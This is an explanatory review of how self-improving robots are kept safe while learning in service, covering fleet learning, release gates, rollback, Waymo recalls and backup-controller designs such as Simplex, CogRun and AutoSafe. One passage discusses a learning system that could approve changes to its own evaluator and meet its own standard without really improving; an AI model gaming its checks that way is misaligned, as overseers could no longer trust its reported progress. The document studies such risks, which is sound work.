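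### Ninety-six robots learning from their successes

A larger experiment, also with AgiBot robots, removed human corrections from the fleet's learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. One task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, used up to 96 robots. People supplied demonstrations and corrections to build the starting policies, but after that they only labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for safety.

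The method imitates the robots' own successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. If one robot drops the lid of the phone box, the policy trains more on recordings of other robots placing the lid correctly. The policy never imitates the failed movement, but it isn't explicitly penalized for it either.

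Average success across the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, and success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not contributed to the training, which is a better check than testing on robots that had. Still, the phone-packing result of 118 successes in 120 attempts is statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, far above the one in 10,000 that He and colleagues cite as tolerable.

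Small fleets sometimes performed worse after learning. When two robots learned to plug in a charger and unplug a phone, success fell from 60% to 40%, while sixteen robots raised it to 97.5%. With eight robots, success at phone packing fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails. This is a practical hazard for a customer with only a few robots, because a method that works well across a large fleet can make theirs worse without the customer noticing. Experience also accumulated unevenly in the large fleet. During the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts and others failed in most of theirs.

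Training on human corrections could go wrong in the same way, and more severely. In the stage that built the starting policies, training on corrections from a single robot cut the success rate at assembling a stool from 63.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues think the policy may have overfitted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

The success criteria in the final tests show how a yes-or-no label can carry some information about harm. A robot arranging flowers failed if it knocked the vase over or moved it more than two centimetres, and a robot assembling a stool failed if it poked the table. If operators label training attempts by the same rules, the policy never imitates an attempt that ended with the vase on its side. This safeguard takes little effort and requires no change to the learning method. However, it misses hazards the rules don't list, so an attempt that gripped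 the vase almost hard enough to crack it would still pass.

The fleet also had a hazard that came from the computer system rather than from learning. The robots sent their camera images to a remote data centre, which sent back movements. If the program controlling a robot crashed and restarted, a movement computed for the earlier scene could arrive after the restart, and the robot would carry it out even though the scene had changed. A crash or other fault occurred somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes. Yu and colleagues tagged every message with the identity of the program that had requested it and discarded replies addressed to a program that was no longer running.

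The fleet method sets no explicit limit on distance from the starting policy, although the robots can imitate only what some robot has already done. RLT, one of the methods it was compared with, does set a limit. It freezes the VLA and trains a small network to adjust the arm commands, with a cap on how far each command may differ from the one the VLA proposed. It does not adjust the grippers. Unlike the limit from exp(Q/λ), this cap holds however high the estimated value is. But it limits distance rather than harm, and a small adjustment is enough to push a hand against the edge of a table. RLT scored lower than the fleet method on all five tasks, but it learned on one robot from far fewer attempts, so the comparison does not show how much the cap affected its performance.

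### Corrections as examples and as constraints

*π∗0.6* comes from the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. Amin and colleagues had people label the outcomes, reset the scenes and, on some tasks, take over when the robot was going wrong. In box assembly, each round of learning used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an expert intervened. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts received no corrections, and their success rate still rose above 90% after one round.

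The reward here is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large extra penalty for failure. This explicitly favors speed, but it makes a failed attempt much worse than a slow success. Damage affects the reward only if the attempt is labeled a failure. For espresso, an attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the grounds.

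To turn this reward into behaviour, a second network estimates how long the robot still needs to finish. If an action improves that estimate by more than a set threshold, the system tags it as positive. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the tag as an extra input. In service it always receives the positive tag, so in effect it imitates the better actions in its own record. Engineers can push the policy further by exaggerating the difference between tagged and untagged behaviour, but Amin and colleagues warn that doing so too strongly drives movements to the extremes of their range, "leading to aggressive behavior". By default they use the threshold to control the degree of change, without exaggerating the difference. They also restart every round of training from the original pre-trained network, which they found helps to avoid drift.

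The method roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest laundry and on espresso, and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. Another of its experiments is more relevant to hazards. The starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues changed the definition of success so that the collar had to face up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, with no corrections or further demonstrations. A dangerous habit could presumably be trained away the same way, but only if somebody has noticed it, can define it, and can let the robot make several hundred attempts while it still has the habit. If the habit were hitting somebody's hand, those attempts would have to happen in simulation or with a dummy.

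Amin and colleagues tag every human correction as positive, whatever the value estimate. They justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, yet they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In the 96-robot study, six operators each packed the phone box twenty times by remote control, with success rates from 25% to 95%, so a fleet that learns from whoever is on shift may learn from the least successful operators.

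BEE, a method published in September 2026, turns human corrections into a constraint on the policy update. In *Learning while Deploying*, a correction is one recording among many, and a high enough estimated value for another action can outweigh it. A constraint can in principle hold however high that estimate is, so a person who keeps pulling the arm back from the edge of the bench would be setting a rule as well as giving an example. The quality of the corrections then matters even more, because a clumsy one would also constrain the policy. People also correct only what they see in time, and where nobody intervened, there is no correction from which to derive a constraint.

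### Adapting without changing any parameters

All the policy limits described so far apply when training changes a network's parameters. VLRLA, a method published in October 2026, keeps the parameters fixed and uses stored history to adapt the robot's behaviour, much as the parcel arm could change its grip by consulting a log.

Some limits are ineffective when a robot's stored history changes its behavior but its parameters stay the same. The penalty that Josifovski and colleagues placed on changes to important parameters would be zero, however differently the robot behaved. A limit on probabilities, like the one in *Learning while Deploying*, could still work, but only if engineers compared the robot's choices with and without the stored history.

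Fixed parameters have a safety advantage, because an operator can delete a history that causes bad behaviour and restore the robot's original behaviour. But the risk then lies in the history. If a robot once reached across a person's side of the bench without incident and stored the attempt as a success, it may do so again whenever the scene looks similar. And if each robot keeps its own history, two robots with identical software can behave differently, so operators can no longer assume that a test of one applies to the other.

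## Testing each new version before the robots use it

The AgiBot fleet in *Learning while Deploying* loaded each new policy between one attempt and the next, and the published procedure had no test in between. A release gate adds that test. The robots keep working with a fixed policy while the learning goes on elsewhere:

1. The robots run one fixed version, the incumbent, and record what happens.
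2. A training computer uses the recordings to produce a changed version, the candidate.
3. Engineers, or a program they have written, test the candidate against the incumbent.
4. If the candidate meets the acceptance rule, it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the robots carry on as before.
5. The old version stays in storage. If the new one does badly in service, the robots return to it, which engineers call a rollback.

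Between releases, such a robot is much like an ordinary machine. A hazard analysis of the current version stays valid while that version runs, provided the robot's surroundings and stored history don't change much. Most of the safety case therefore depends on testing each version before release.

### A gate tried on deliberately damaged skills

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a gate works by deliberately giving it bad candidates. Their system, which ran only in simulation, keeps the component that chooses between skills fixed and stores each skill as a numbered version. If the robot starts to behave differently, the record shows which version was running at the time.

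In the test, two simulated arms fitted a peg into a hole. Training ran for 13 rounds, and the researchers repeated the run with four random seeds. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the newly trained candidate with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. The gate tested the candidate and the incumbent on 30 fresh attempts each and accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's.

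The gate stopped all twelve damaged versions. But the damage reduced the reward by 16% to 36%, so a gate set at 10% was almost certain to catch it, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. The results for undamaged candidates are more informative. The gate rejected 22.5% of them overall, with none rejected for two of the seeds and 40% and 50% rejected for the other two. Nobody knows how many of these were rightly rejected, because ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

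Rollback alone did less well. The robot accepted every candidate and restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. This reversed nine of the twelve damaged versions and no sound ones. The three misses all came from one run, where the losses ranged from 6% to 13.4%, below the 15% trigger. Rollback also starts only after the robot has used the bad version, and restoring the old parameters can't undo any injuries caused in the meantime.

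The 10% tolerance allows small losses to accumulate over many releases, which the experiment was too short to show. The test compares each candidate only with the version just before it, so a skill could get 9% worse at every release and still pass. After ten such releases, its reward would be 39% of the original. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well would prevent this.

The gate measured reward, a running score for progress with the task. Qin and colleagues preferred it to the success rate because success was so rare that a skill might score zero both before and after it was damaged. Reward makes sense for detecting lost skill, but the gate had no separate test for force or collisions, so a candidate that jammed the peg in harder could have passed.

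The released code has fewer safeguards than its documentation describes, as Qin and colleagues openly acknowledge. The gate, the register of versions and the rollback run in a separate experiment script, while the software that controls the robot only compares each skill with its own past reward. It does not check whether a new skill's inputs and outputs fit the rest of the system, and it has no time limits, no fallback to another skill and no safe way to abort. The evaluated system switches between skills on a timer instead of using its planner.

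Their safety shield shows how an acceptance test can mislead. On five of the six tasks, the shield removed at least 98% of safety violations, but only by replacing the robot's whole command with zero on nearly every step, because someone had put a no-go zone in the middle of the workspace. No task succeeded with the shield on. The original test counted violations but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot got an almost perfect score. A test that counts only completed tasks would miss safety violations.

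### ROBO-COP's test of one skill at a time

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system with a gate built around individual skills. A general-purpose vision-language model, called the orchestrator, writes a short program for each task, which can call scripted motions or a VLA policy. Other AI models cut recordings of the tasks into skills, such as picking up a cup, and keep the ones that worked even if the whole task failed. When a language model judges that these recordings could fix a recurring failure, it starts training and names up to four skills that the candidate version should improve.

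The candidate then has a trial period of up to 25 attempts at the real task, or ten in the experiments with a physical arm. ROBO-COP adopts it only if all of these hold:

- A language model reviews the attempts and confirms that the candidate can do the skills it was trained for.
- The task success rate is no more than 10 percentage points below its recent level.
- Skills that earlier updates improved do not finish more than 10 points less often than before.

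This test takes place on the job, so an unproven policy controls the arm. If the policy fails, the orchestrator can switch to the incumbent policy or to scripted motion. The robot may then still complete the task, but switching can't undo what has already happened, such as a spilled drink.

On three tasks with a physical arm, ROBO-COP averaged 50.0% success in held-out tests, compared with 38.3% for the same system with a frozen policy. These tests used starting arrangements that played no part in the learning. The whole gain came from one task, emptying a pot with a lid, where successes rose from 7 to 14 in 20. Success stayed at 40% on the second task, where the gate rejected the candidate, and on the third, where the system never started training. When Zhang and colleagues forced an update on the third task and skipped the gate, success fell to 20%.

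The simulations give somewhat better evidence for the gate itself. Across ten tasks, average success was 64.8% with a frozen policy, 65.8% with training on a fixed schedule and no gate, and 73.8% with ROBO-COP, which rejected five of its twelve candidates. But each system went through the learning process only once per task, and one block-sorting task accounted for more than half of ROBO-COP's gain over the frozen policy.

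### What happens to the other skills

A neural network usually keeps all its skills in the same parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce errors on the examples it is given, so it can damage a skill that has no examples among them. Researchers call this forgetting. ROBO-COP starts every candidate from the original network and trains it on all the recordings so far, which stops damage from building up over successive updates. The new candidate may still fail to relearn something the last one could do.

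The check on earlier skills would miss much of this. It covers only skills that an adopted update was meant to improve, so a loss of the original network's abilities would show up only in the overall success rate. It needs at least five uses of a skill during the trial, and it matches instructions by their exact wording, so it treats "pick up the blue can" and "grasp the blue can" as different skills. It also counts a skill as finished if the arm stops moving, even if the cup is over the wrong bin.

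In the simulated held-out tests, ROBO-COP had a lower success rate than the frozen-policy system on three of the six tasks with an adopted update. It scored 72% at taking bananas out of a bin, compared with 90% for the frozen-policy system, 76% compared with 90% at finding the biggest fruit, and 86% compared with 92% at returning a misplaced object. Forgetting may explain some of this, but the systems had also built up different memories, and their results differed by as much on tasks where ROBO-COP kept the original policy. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues adapted a policy for each task separately and report no test of whether the one adapted for bananas could still sort cans.

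Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings into the training, as the AgiBot fleet did, or by penalising changes to important parameters, as Josifovski and colleagues did. Qin and colleagues gave each skill its own parameters, so an update to one could not overwrite another. Separate skills can still interfere with each other, because each starts with the arms where the previous one left them. When four policies took turns on a timed schedule, the peg was still in place at the end of only 2% of the attempts that had got it there, against 73% for one policy trained with the same total budget. A gate therefore has to test the complete robot as well as the changed skill.

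A robot can remember how to do a task but forget how to do it carefully. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, cites simulations by Coursey and colleagues in which reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety. The parcel arm's gate should therefore include glass bottles and measure how hard the arm grips them, even in a month when the warehouse handles only cartons.

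### How much a clean test can show

The bound that He and colleagues give for failure-free trials also works in reverse. After n clean, independent trials, the highest failure rate p still possible at 95% confidence is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The last column of the table is based on the parcel arm's rate of ten picks a minute.

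| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 | 1 minute |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 50 hours |

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so if a robot drops one parcel in 300 trials, its true drop rate could be as high as 1.6%. The trials must also resemble the work, because 300 picks of the same box in the same place are weak evidence of how well the robot handles other boxes.

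The tests that Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used, with 10 to 30 attempts, are far too short to assess the risk of rare accidents. They are noisy even as tests of competence. Suppose the incumbent normally succeeds half the time, and a candidate passes a ten-attempt trial if it scores no more than 10 percentage points below that. Leaving ROBO-COP's fallback aside, an equally good candidate has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding three times or fewer and being rejected. A candidate that succeeds only 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing.

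### What frequent updates do to the evidence

Suppose the parcel arm trains every night, and each candidate must complete 300 test picks without a failure. If every candidate passes, the arm completes almost 110,000 test picks in a year without a failure. These picks show that the average failure rate across all the year's versions was very low. But only 300 of them tested tonight's version, so it could still fail once in a hundred picks.

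Repeated testing also gives bad candidates more chances to pass. A candidate that fails 1% of the time passes a 300-pick test about one time in twenty. If training produced such a candidate every night for a month, the chance that at least one would pass would be 78%.

Zhou and colleagues give a general limit for risk that accumulates in this way. If δₖ is a valid bound on the probability of a physical violation in round k, the probability of any violation over K rounds is at most

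δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

The rounds need not be independent, but a bound isn't valid if it was calculated for an old version or for a floor that has since become slippery. Rejected candidates count too, because their trials can hurt someone.

The same calculation applies to wrongly accepted versions. To keep the chance of accepting any version with a 1% failure rate below 5% over a whole year of nightly updates, each test can have at most a 0.05/365 chance of accepting such a version. That takes nearly 900 clean picks a night instead of 300. The test would last about an hour and a half, which a warehouse could probably manage. But showing that the failure rate is ten times lower would take ten times as many picks.

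Releasing new versions less often would allow more testing of each one. If the warehouse saved a month's learning for one release, the same testing time would cover 9,000 picks by a single candidate, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 3,000. However, the version in use would keep a flaw for up to a month after the arm had learned to avoid it.

### An evaluator outside the learner's reach

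Zhou and colleagues want two separate evaluators. One belongs to the learning system and decides which changes to keep. The other is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the learning system cannot read, train on or modify. They argue that an evaluator that approves changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without the robot improving. And if the same model proposes an action and assesses its safety, one mistaken prediction can make both decisions wrong.

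Records can also mislead the judge. If the log leaves out the times a person caught the arm, a task the robot finished with help looks like one it finished safely on its own.

ROBO-COP meets part of this standard because training the policy never changes the reviewer. However, the same Gemini model runs the orchestrator, orders the training and reviews the result, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three.

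A hidden test can still become unreliable if the learning system sees the scores. Suppose the arm submits 50 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Some of that candidate's lead will be luck, and later candidates may come to suit the test better than the warehouse. Zhou and colleagues call for fresh tests or a statistical correction whenever scores influence what happens next. A fixed test also grows out of date as the warehouse changes, so they would let people outside the learning system add tasks, then either retest older versions or keep some tasks unchanged for comparison.

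They also treat keeping an update and allowing it to run near people as separate decisions. A higher score may justify keeping the update, but running it near people requires evidence about how the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller perform together in the conditions where the robot will work.

### RoboSAPIENS and checks during service

A robot that encounters a stuck screw needs to adapt before next month's release. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on robots that adapt themselves, proposes to check each adaptation on the spot. It uses a standard loop for self-adapting software, in which the system monitors itself, analyses any anomaly, plans a response and executes it. Between planning and execution, the project adds a step called "Legitimate" that tests the plan against safety and performance requirements.

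A robot that takes laptops apart, for example, would detect that a screw won't turn and use past data to work out why. It would then plan to change its tool or push harder, try the plan in a simulation of itself, and act only if the plan passes. A second component, the trustworthiness checker, sits between the adaptation loop and the robot's controller. It enforces basic safety rules even on approved plans, because the assumptions behind the approval may be wrong.

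The second check is needed because adaptation is most useful when something unexpected has happened, which is also when the simulation is most likely to be wrong. If the model omits a swollen battery under the screw, pushing harder will look safe in simulation. Gathering better data can also be hazardous. In the project's ship example, the vessel must steer a zigzag course so that the system can relearn how it moves, which is acceptable only with enough clear water around it. The proposal describes the architecture and planned trials but gives no measurements of how many unsafe adaptations either check would stop.

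### Waymo's robotaxis and the limits of a release

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updates its cars through software releases. Its recall filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe what went wrong in service.

In the first 2026 case, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. That day Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

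The second case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned freeway construction zones and took longer to resolve. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, all its driverless cars had software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one.

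Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which describes later filings, lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that in November California barred Waymo from its freeways and the company stopped freeway driving across the United States while it worked on another remedy.

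Waymo's software update for how its cars respond to school buses had a similar history. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had the update by the time of that filing. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and Reuters reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

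These hazards arose because fixed software dealt badly with certain situations. The filings describe software that Waymo replaces on particular dates, and the cars behaved differently only after they received a new release or new operating limits. With online learning, a car would instead change its own behaviour from experience on the road. The filings also do not attribute the flood or freeway defects to an update that damaged an earlier skill.

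General driving tests can also miss failures as rare as the closed-lane entries. Waymo said in May that it provided over half a million trips a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). At that rate, eleven closed-lane entries in forty days is roughly one per 260,000 trips. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would have needed almost 800,000 trips without an entry to show that a new release did better. The estimate is crude because many trips never use a freeway, but ordinary driving is clearly an inefficient way to test for this failure. A useful gate would send the new release through hundreds of different closures, with cones missing, signs hidden and other hazards nearby.

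### Injuries in the public record

None of these filings or news reports attributes an injury to a machine that learned in service. IBTimes UK reports no injuries in the flood, and Reuters reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. Tiền Phong reports that in May a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Another Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators have opened inquiries. Neither account links the collision to learning on the road.

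We can learn very little from these reports about the safety of robots that do learn in service, because the cars in them ran released software. An injury caused by such learning would also be hard to identify from the recall form, which has entries for the component, the defect and the remedy, but none for when or how the software acquired the behaviour. Waymo left the entry for the cause blank in both the flood and freeway filings. Zhou and colleagues want developers to record near misses, the severity of violations and delays in human intervention, including during rejected trials and immediately after updates. Investigators could then at least compare a robot's behaviour before and after the update that preceded an accident.

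## Mobile robots that learn on board with a backup controller

Engineers can give a backup controller to a robot that has to learn during a trip, when a release gate is unsuitable. For example, a legged robot crossing a forest without a radio link may update its policy many times between one tree and the next, and nobody can run 300 clean trials on each update.

The standard design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for designs of this kind. Simplex works in a cycle:

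1. The learning controller chooses the robot's actions and keeps learning from the results.
2. A monitor checks, many times a second, whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from its present state.
3. If the robot is about to lose that possibility, the backup takes over. It is simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves, and safety is its only task.
4. When the robot is well within its limits again, the learning controller gets control back.

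The monitor checks the robot's state rather than its policy, so in principle a new policy does not put the check out of date.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A robot can be unharmed and already past saving. If it runs towards a tree at speed v and can brake at a rate b, it stops in time only if its distance d from the tree satisfies

d > v² / (2b)

A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If a tree is half a metre ahead, the robot has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the robot within its safety limits. This set depends on the backup as well as the robot, since a backup that can swerve will recover from some states in which braking would not prevent a collision.

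Most robots have more than two quantities to track, so engineers often approximate the recoverable set with an ellipsoid. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use this form:

V(s) = sᵀPs

The learning controller acts if 1 − V(s) > m. Otherwise the backup acts.

Here s lists how far the robot is from its target state. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, s contains the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The matrix P weights and combines these into one number that is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. The constant m is the margin at which the backup takes over.

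Suppose V had only two terms, (x/0.5)² for a cart that must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre and (θ/45)² for a pole that must stay within 45 degrees of upright. With the cart at 0.3 metres and the pole at 27 degrees, each is at 60% of its limit. V is then 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which leaves a margin of 0.28. This is below m = 0.3, so the backup would already be in control.

Engineers calculate P and the backup's gains together before the robot starts work. They look for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits and on which the backup always reduces V without needing more force than the motors can produce. If V always falls at the edge, the robot cannot cross it. This guarantee holds only for the model used in the calculation.

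### CogRun's twenty trips through a forest

Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, tested a system of this kind, called CogRun, on a four-legged robot in real forests. The robot had no map and did all its computing on board, on a device that drew 30 watts. The learning controller ran on the graphics processor and gave commands about 20 times a second, while the backup controller ran separately on the main processor 200 times a second. Since no command came over a network, the robot avoided the AgiBot fleet's problem with late replies.

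CogRun's safety set for the forest requires the robot to be at least 1.2 metres from the nearest obstacle and its body height to be between 0.15 and 0.45 metres. The learning controller acts while both conditions hold, and the backup controller acts when either fails.

This is looser than the Simplex rule, because the backup starts only after the robot has left the set. Cai and colleagues define the set as the states in which the robot must always remain, so every takeover begins with a violation. This hardly matters for trees, because 1.2 metres is only a warning distance. The height condition gives much less warning, because a robot whose body has sunk to 0.15 metres may already be falling. The set also has no condition on tilt.

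CogRun stores experience from the robot's own attempts and from the backup controller in separate memories and trains on both. It favours experiences that are recent, of a common type or similar to the present situation. As the robot nears the edge of its safety set, CogRun also mixes past backup actions from similar situations into the learned command. The reward penalises every step on which the backup is in control, whereas the reward in *Learning while Deploying* had no penalty for human takeovers.

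In the first experiment, the robot had to cover about 30 metres between trees, dips and holes hidden under leaves. Cai and colleagues report that the robot neither fell nor collided while learning, and that within tens of trips it reached the goal faster than the backup controller did alone. Their evidence is a video and reward curves.

In the second experiment, which includes counts, the policy had to turn camera features directly into commands for the body's acceleration on a forest path of packed dirt and rounded stones. The experiment compared CogRun with three other methods. Two were earlier designs from the same group: the system in *Runtime Learning Machine* and its successor, which Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) introduced in *Real-DRL*. The third was model predictive shielding, in which the monitor simulates ahead to check that the backup could still recover. Each method learned over 20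 consecutive trips.

| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The Runtime Learning Machine's 11 completions are calculated by subtracting its nine failures from the 20 trips. A dead zone is a place the robot can physically reach but whose demands it cannot safely meet.

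These numbers come from 80 trips by one type of robot on one path. If the trips were independent, a gap as wide as 0 against 9 falls and collisions would arise by chance less than once in 500 comparisons, so CogRun probably did better on this path. But each method's 20 trips came from a single learning run, and a method that began badly could keep failing for the same reason. Several separate runs per method would have been more informative. Even 20 trips without a fall or collision are compatible with a true rate of falls and collisions of about 14%.

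It is also hard to tell which part of CogRun reduced collisions. In this experiment, its backup combined Real-DRL's physics-based controller with a separate route planner that steers around obstacles. Cai and colleagues do not say whether the other methods had the planner. If they lacked it, the planner could account for some of the reduction.

Cai and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the method's parts only in simulation, on a three-wheeled off-road vehicle. Over five random seeds of 60 episodes each, choosing relevant experiences earned more reward than choosing them at random, and adding past backup actions to the command earned the most. Reward is an indirect measure of safety because it also includes speed and progress. In a further trial, the legged robot learned for five trips on the stony path and then continued on a leaf-covered forest floor and on cobblestones. Cai and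 colleagues report that it stayed safe, and their evidence is again a video.

### Two earlier guarantees and the same forest path

*Runtime Learning Machine* aims at what it calls lifetime safety, which means that the robot never leaves its safety set at any stage of learning, however badly the learned policy behaves. To achieve this, the backup redesigns itself at each takeover:

1. It makes a simple model of how the robot moves near its present state.
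2. It picks a target part of the way back towards the centre of the safe region.
3. It calculates new gains for reaching that target without breaking the safety limits or overloading the motors.
4. It drives the robot towards the target for a set time and then returns control.

The backup keeps control for a set time because if it returned control too early, it would have to take over again almost at once, and the learning controller would get little practice. The robot also stores the backup's actions as examples, so the policy can learn how to recover from dangerous situations. In a cart-pole simulation, the policy could stay within the safety limits without the backup by the fifth episode.

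Real-DRL has much the same structure. Mao and colleagues tested it indoors on a real legged robot, in 15-second episodes. A policy trained in simulation broke the safety limits when they moved it directly to the robot, but the learning robot stayed within them with the backup. It also did so when the researchers disturbed its commands, dropped a load of about four pounds on its back, kicked it and pushed it from the side, in several combinations, and when they subjected it to a computing fault. They switched the backup off in the first and twentieth episodes to test the policy alone, and concluded that it had learned to be safe within those 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking.

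Mao and colleagues wrote that their method "can always guarantee the safety of the real robot". Cai and colleagues reported that a robot using it fell or collided on nine of 20 trips along the forest path, and that the Runtime Learning Machine did no better. These results are unusually good evidence about such guarantees because two of the methods' developers also reported the failures. Cai and colleagues do not trace the individual causes. The ground may have violated an assumption of the proof, or the proof may not have covered some hazards. In *Runtime Learning Machine*, for instance, the real robot's safety limits covered only its forward speed and body height, so a robot could stay within both and still hit a tree.

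Earlier results from simulation were more favourable. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), the same group tested a simulated Go2, a commercial legged robot, and left trials on the real machine to future work. Mao and colleagues then simulated rough ground with unexpected ice. Two Simplex-type designs with fixed backups failed: one fell and the other collided. Real-DRL's backup alone was enough to keep the robot safe in this simulation, and it reached all four waypoints in 55.5 seconds. With the learned policy in charge most of the time, the robot took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy.

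### AutoSafe's gradual handover

An abrupt switch to the backup controller can stop a robot from learning. Suppose the learning controller proposes a slightly dangerous action on one occasion and a very dangerous one on another. If the backup replaces both with the same action, the result is the same, and the robot can't learn which proposal was worse. Cao and colleagues showed this on a simulated cart-pole, where the policy had to hold the cart 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the backup's target position. With abrupt switching, takeovers became less frequent for about 20,000 steps, and then the improvement stopped. The cart kept drifting to the boundary, and the backup kept having to bring it back.

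Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

action = (1 − λ) · learned action + λ · backup action

The weight λ is 0 when the robot is well inside the recoverable set and 1 at the boundary where the backup has full control. It also reduces random exploration. At λ = 0.5, the spread of the learned commands, measured as variance, falls to a quarter. In between, λ depends on the remaining margin z, which runs from 1 in the interior to 0 at the boundary, and on a sharpness p:

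λ = (exp(p(1 − z)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

| Margin left | Backup's share at p = 1 | At p = 10 | At p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.7% | almost none |
| 10% | 85% | 37% | 8% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The robot learns p, which ranges from 1 to 25, along with its policy and from the same reward. This is the part of AutoSafe that most needs watching. Cao and colleagues found that p rose when the task conflicted with the backup's target, so the backup's share at a given margin fell. At the top of the range, AutoSafe is almost an abrupt switch again. The backup still takes full control at the boundary whatever p is, but by then training on a performance reward has removed most of its influence before the boundary.

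Another problem with blending is that the average of two permissible motor commands, though also permissible, may be unsafe. If the learned policy steers left of a tree and the backup steers right, the average goes into the tree. AutoSafe still hands full control to the backup at the boundary of the recoverable set, so a bad average should do no harm as long as that set is accurate.

In simulation, AutoSafe had no safety violations on any of four tasks: balancing a pole, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor and walking a legged robot. Ordinary Simplex also had none on the first two, but it averaged 50 per training run on the quadrotor and 0.2 on the legged robot. AutoSafe got far more reward than Simplex on the quadrotor, but its lead on the legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs.

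On the quadrotor and the legged robot, AutoSafe had no violations in runs with m = 0.5, which gives the backup full control while half the margin is left. With m = 0, the theoretical edge of the recoverable set, it averaged one violation per run on each robot. But the larger margin reduced the legged robot's average reward from 3,485 to 2,015.

Cao and colleagues also tested AutoSafe on a real cart-pole, in three runs. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, controlled the cart 50 times a second, while a remote workstation did the training and sent new parameters from time to time. They report that the system stayed safe and improved at its task, and that λ fell during training, meaning the system relied less on the backup. They plot this fall but don't quantify it in their discussion.

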